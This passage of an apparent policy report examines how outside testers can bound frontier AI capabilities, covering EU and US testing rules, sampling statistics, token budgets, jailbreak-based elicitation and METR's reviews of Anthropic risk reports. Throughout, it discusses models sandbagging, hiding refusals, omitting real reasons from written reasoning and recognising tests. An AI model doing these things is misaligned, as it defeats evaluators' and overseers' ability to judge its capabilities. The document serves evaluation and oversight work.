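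The Commission took a tougher tone in public. On 11 September, a spokesman said it could evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

Article 92 allows an evaluation when the answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient, and by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the European Council to ensure full enforcement of the Act, with the Commission's questions followed by steps from evaluations to fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic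 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

The AI Office is also still collecting ideas on how in-depth testing should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations". In these, outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The workshop's questions include whether those experts should see internal-only models and training data, and how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work.

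### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more detailed rules on testing than the Act, but it does not itself give the AI Office access to models. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on dangerous capabilities. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

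Signatories promise to follow the chapter in their own tests and in those they commission from outsiders. The AI Office can ask for test records, including results. It doesn't automatically get a helpful-only model that a signatory gives to an outside evaluator.

The chapter's definition of "model" is useful for an inability argument. Under it, one model may have many versions, and an assessment of systemic risk generally covers all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A checkpoint from just before refusal training could fit this definition, but a much weaker one from early in training probably wouldn't. The definition might help the Commission argue for a broad reading of Article 92, but the Act's own definitions take priority.

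Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that reduces the risk of sandbagging. It lists fine-tuning as an example, alongside better prompts, tools and more computing time. Signatories must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, which may be the stricter rule. If a realistic adversary could fine-tune the model, for instance because its weights are public, a developer that tests only with prompts has not matched that adversary.

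Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams get "adequate" access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A signatory can therefore avoid supplying a helpful-only version by never making one. It must still deal with refusals in some other way, because the same appendix requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower capability scores.

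The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and test methods. METR had only 10 for Claude Opus 5.5, whose developer, Anthropic, has signed the code. This doesn't prove that Anthropic breached the code, because the 20 days are an example and METR's work may not have been the outside evaluation that the code requires.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must appoint qualified outside evaluators, and must not store or analyse those evaluators' questions and answers without permission. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is similar to one already accepted as safe and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The second exception is an inability argument, since it takes benchmark scores as evidence that the new model is no more capable than the earlier one. A model that refused or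 sandbagged on those benchmarks could therefore wrongly qualify.

The code requires signatories to test models at chosen points throughout development, but these tests can be simple automated ones that don't meet the standards in Appendix 3. Signatories must complete the full process, with its rules on elicitation and access, before putting a model on the market. The code covers the period before release more clearly than Article 92 does, though it leaves the developer in charge of the tests.

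Some in the industry had wanted weaker rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, along with time, computing budgets and engineering support. It argued this went far beyond the existing practice of admitting selected testers under strict security rules. It suggested relying more on outside research after release and on bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

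The worry about security is reasonable, and under the final code developers are to consider it when they give evaluators deeper access. But the proposed substitutes would do little to test a claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. People looking for flaws in a released product mostly learn how well its safeguards work, and they learn this after the model is public.

### The United States

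President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. It does not cover biological or chemical weapons. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified set of cyber tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

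Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this provision to require a licence or approval for new models. It doesn't mention helpful-only versions, checkpoints or fine-tuning, so a developer and the government would have to agree on these, as they already do under CAISI's voluntary agreements.

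Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the period in the EU code. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The system is poorly suited to checking inability arguments, in which a developer claims that its model is too weak to be dangerous. The 30 days of access apply only to models that the NSA has already judged highly capable, and a developer making this argument is claiming that its model falls below that threshold. If the NSA tested a version that refuses cyber tasks, a capable model could score below the threshold, and the government would lose the longer access period in which it might have found the mistake.

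Outsiders can't check how well the tests avoid this, because the government had not published the framework as of September. A White House official said in Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the agencies had finished it by its August deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as independent assessors.

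The state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about how they manage risks, but it gives no state agency a right to test versions of a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also appears to give nobody access to model versions. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 explanation by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors might ask to see model versions, but a duty to undergo an audit does not by itself create a right to run capability tests.

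## Upper bounds that can be set without this access

A British or American tester who asks for a helpful-only version, checkpoints or permission to fine-tune may get none of them. The tester can still run the released model, but then has to decide how much a low score proves. One success would show that the model can do a task, while a failure is evidence only about the version, prompt, tools and computing budget used. An upper bound is a level that the tester can say the model's capability does not exceed, with stated confidence and assumptions. A tester who infers an upper bound from a series of failures has to allow for both sampling error and the elicitation gap.

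### Sampling error and the elicitation gap

Sampling error arises because a tester can make only a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model fails all of 60 independent attempts at some kind of task. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. When there are no successes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 300 failures would lower it to about 1%.

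The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 60 attempts were five tries at each of 12 tasks, and the model fails a given task for the same reason every time, the test gives little more information than 12 attempts would. The bound for 12 failures is about 22%.

A low success rate per attempt can also be dangerous if the attacker loses little by failing and can tell when an attempt has worked. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

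Running more attempts does not narrow the elicitation gap. If a clumsy prompt caused the first 60 failures, the next 600 attempts would probably fail too. The 5% bound therefore holds only for the model version, method, computing budget and kind of task tested.

To allow for sampling error in the earlier inequality, *S* + *G* + *D* < *T*, a tester can replace the observed score, *S*, with its upper limit, *U*. Leaving aside *D*, the gains after release, the elicitation gap *G* and the danger threshold *T* must then satisfy

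*U* + *G* < *T*.

In the earlier invented example, a helpful-only model solved 40 of 200 tasks, which gave an upper limit of 26% against a threshold of 30%. The argument that the model is below the threshold holds only if better elicitation would add less than 4 percentage points. With 2,000 tasks and the same 20% score, the upper limit would fall to about 22%, and the margin would grow to 8 points. Even with unlimited tasks, the margin would be only 10 points, and the tester still wouldn't know whether better elicitation would add 3 points or 18.

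The 95% confidence applies only to *U*. A tester who reports being "95% confident that the model is below 30%" has assumed that *G* is under 4 points, and should state and justify that assumption. Without special access, the justification has to come from the released model, from other models or from the developer.

### Jailbreaks and written reasoning

A tester can try to jailbreak the released model into attempting the tasks it refuses. In the example, that model solved 28 tasks and refused 60. Suppose that jailbreaks get it to attempt 50 of the 60 and it solves 8 of those. Its total rises to 36, and counting the 10 remaining refusals as successes makes 46, or 23%. The upper limit is about 29%, so jailbreaks have provided most of the information that testing a helpful-only model would.

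This depends on the jailbreaks working. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a skilled government tester may often succeed. But testers learn nothing about capability from a failed jailbreak. As developers improve their safeguards, testers who have only the released model will find it harder to learn what it can do.

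A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Testers can check for this by using the same jailbreak on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. In the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a jailbreak barely changed the model's accuracy on science questions, but that was one technique on one model. Che and colleagues compared prompts with fine-tuning and found that jailbreaks are also poor at recovering knowledge that training has suppressed. Jailbreaks therefore help measure the part of the gap that comes from refusals, but they don't provide an upper bound on the rest.

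Reading the model's written reasoning helps a tester sort the failures by cause. The reasoning may show that the model decided not to help, misunderstood the task, ran out of time or got the chemistry wrong. Only getting the chemistry wrong looks like inability. If the reasoning shows that 15 failures were deliberate, the tester should count them as refusals when working out the worst case.

The tester needs the model's full reasoning for this, and developers don't always supply it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did give METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies.

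A model's written reasoning can reveal a hidden refusal, but it is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the model can leave its real reasons out. AISI's December findings also suggest that signs of hidden refusal in written reasoning are becoming less reliable. A transcript that appears to show honest effort is evidence against sandbagging, but it doesn't set an upper bound on how much better the model could do with other prompts or training.

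### Larger computing budgets

Testers with ordinary access can measure the effect of computing budget better than any other part of the elicitation gap, because doing so mostly takes money. An agent uses tokens as it reasons, runs commands and reads the results. Testers usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens, so a model that would have succeeded with more scores zero.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on older and newer models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

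AISI also found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or more than 5 points per doubling. At that rate, one doubling would defeat the inability argument in the example with a 4-point allowance.

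AISI's *More compute, more capability* then extended the work beyond cybersecurity. The table gives the main results and those from a separate AISI study of two simulated networks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Test | Change in tokens per attempt | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, models at the frontier | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
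| Short cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 10 million to 100 million | Performance rose by up to 59%, with no plateau |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
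| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to carry out the attacks on simulated networks. That matters for the beginner in the cyber safety case, who can't write better agent software but can pay for a longer run.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. No model in its tests completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures and could have wrongly concluded that the models were incapable of the attack.

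A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A plateau is better evidence of the model's limit, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that caps on turns or time can flatten the curve before the model reaches that limit. The study deliberately used simple methods: bigger budgets, summaries that let the model continue after filling its memory, and repeated submissions. The paper describes its results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

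Feedback also affects the result. In one version of the experiment, the model received confirmation of whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only an acknowledgment of the submission. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback helped most where the model could use it to keep searching. Someone attacking a computer network often gets such feedback, because the break-in either works or doesn't, whereas someone growing a virus may wait days for an ambiguous result. The cyber figures therefore shouldn't be applied to biology. The plateau on HealthBench doesn't establish what would happen in biology either, because answering patients' questions is very different from planning a laboratory experiment.

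The cost is manageable for many reviews. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost about $10,000. The beginner in the cyber template has $1,000 to spend, enough for about 100 attempts. A government tester can therefore match that budget and report the chance of at least one success, but it can't match a state's budget in the same way.

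Testing with a large budget shows how well the released model performs with the tester's own tools, up to that budget. It doesn't show how the model would perform without refusals or after retraining. A tester also can't safely apply the gap measured on last year's model to a new one, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing.

### Evidence from open-weight models and from the developer

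A tester who can't fine-tune a closed model can fine-tune an open-weight model of similar ability and see how much its score rises. Such models are becoming easier to find. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open-weight models in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

If training adds 12 points to the open model's score, a developer who assumes a 4-point gap for its closed model needs to justify the smaller figure. If training adds only 2 points, that is weak evidence that the closed model's gap is small, because the two models may have had different training data, and the closed one may already have had more training in the dangerous skill or have learned to hide it. The open model's gain is therefore only an estimate of the closed model's gap, which could be larger.

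The developer can measure much of the gap directly, since it has the helpful-only version, the checkpoints and the training software. Its results are the best substitute for access if the tester can trust them. A useful signed statement would list the version behind each score, how often that version refused, the computing budget, and any fine-tuning the developer tried. It should also disclose the highest score from any version, including versions that the developer left out of its published report.

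A tester can rerun some of the tasks on the released model. If the scores don't match the developer's, something is wrong. Matching scores confirm the developer's results for the released model, but not for versions that only the developer has. A signature makes somebody answerable for a false statement, but it can't correct an honest mistake or a test that was too easy or too short.

A developer's statement can rest on thin evidence, as it did in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Most of the automated tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do AI research had become too easy for it, and Anthropic's finding about its capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such a model automating research was very low. METR, which had additional non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic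 Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. An outsider has no good way to derive an upper bound from 16 opinions, although the staff may well have been right, since using the model in their daily work gave them evidence that no short test could.

### How much margin to leave

When a tester can't measure the gap, a reviewer can instead use the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues wanted. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested a similar "safety buffer". It reviewed cheap improvements such as teaching a model to use tools, asking it to reason step by step, and choosing the best of many answers.

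"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) expresses each improvement made after training as a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*. Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

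These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a new model's first score already includes many of these gains. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments and had low confidence in the individual estimates. They often could give only a minimum for the gain, but a reviewer needs a maximum to set a margin.

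More recent work measures how performance changes with computing during use. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing during use to perform equally well. By that estimate, AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be equivalent to roughly 8 or 9 times as much training. The comparison is rough, because MIRI found that the ratio varies between tasks and that models with more training score higher at any given budget. For a particular review, AISI's approach is better, because it measures the model in question on the relevant tasks at several budgets.

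AISI's results suggest that margins of a few points are much too small near a threshold. Suppose a reviewer treats an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on cyber tasks as dangerous. A test at 2.5 million tokens might give 2 hours, which leaves a margin of a factor of 20. The same test at 50 million tokens might give 14 hours, which leaves a factor of less than 3 to cover better tools, fine-tuning and anything else that could raise the result.

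Forecasts of when the next model will cross the threshold have the same weakness. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens per task, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. AISI later found that the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens.

A margin works best for a weak model. If the released model makes a real attempt at 60 varied tasks and solves none, the upper limit on its success rate is about 5%, and a 30% threshold leaves 25 points for the gap. That would cover the 18 points that $50,000 of training added in the earlier example, but it might not cover the same training combined with a much larger computing budget. Nobody has a reliable rule for how such gains add up, so the reviewer has to choose the margin by judgement, and should publish it before seeing the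 scores so that it can't be adjusted to fit them.

### METR's verdict on an argument from limited capability

In October 2026, METR reviewed the safety argument in Anthropic's August risk report without running new tests of the models. The report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, and its first premise was that the models had limited covert capabilities.

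Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

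Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no helpful-only model, checkpoint or fine-tuned version to test. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Their verdict is a credible judgement from people who test frontier models professionally, but it does not establish an upper bound. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would widen the elicitation gap, and readers of the report can't measure that gap. Anthropic also acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so a favourable verdict on the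 July models is weak evidence about their successors.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capability when it agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. Models were much stronger by the second review, which makes the same reason less reassuring.

METR had much deeper access for another review of the August report, this one on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought the report had understated how much research was accelerating.

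The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them can't establish exactly how much the extra access changed. However, they show that an outsider can agree with a developer's overall conclusion and still doubt that a model is below a particular threshold, because arguments that a model lacks a capability depend on the threshold.

Deep access doesn't necessarily help the public to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers still have to rely on its judgement for much of the argument, as they rely on AISI's when AISI keeps its biology results secret.

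### What a tester could defend

The table applies this to the running example of 200 cyber tasks and a 30% threshold. It assumes that the tester used 50 million tokens per attempt, that "such tasks" means tasks like those in the test, and that none of the four checkpoints scored higher than the helpful-only version of the release. Even if no checkpoint scores higher overall, a tester should compare results task by task, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

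| Access | Strongest defensible sentence | What the tester still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Release model only | "With our jailbreaks, tools and budget, the released model solves at most about 29% of such tasks, even if it could do every task it still refused." | The jailbreaks did not weaken its answers, it was not holding back, and better elicitation would add less than 1 point |
| Helpful-only version added | "A version that does not refuse, and matches the released model on harmless tasks, solves at most about 26% of such tasks with our tools and budget." | It was not holding back, and better elicitation would add less than 4 points |
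| Checkpoints added | "That 26% limit also holds for the four checkpoints we tested, and we found no unexplained fall in dangerous skills during training." | No version hid the skill throughout, no important change fell between checkpoints, and better elicitation would add less than 4 points |
| Fine-tuning added | "The model solves at most about 29% of such tasks after training on four worked solutions, and at most about 45% after $50,000 of training with our data and methods. It solved 38% in the longer test, so we cannot call it incapable if an adversary could do the same." | For the 29% and 45% limits, the adversary has no better data, methods or tools, and the model did not resist the training |
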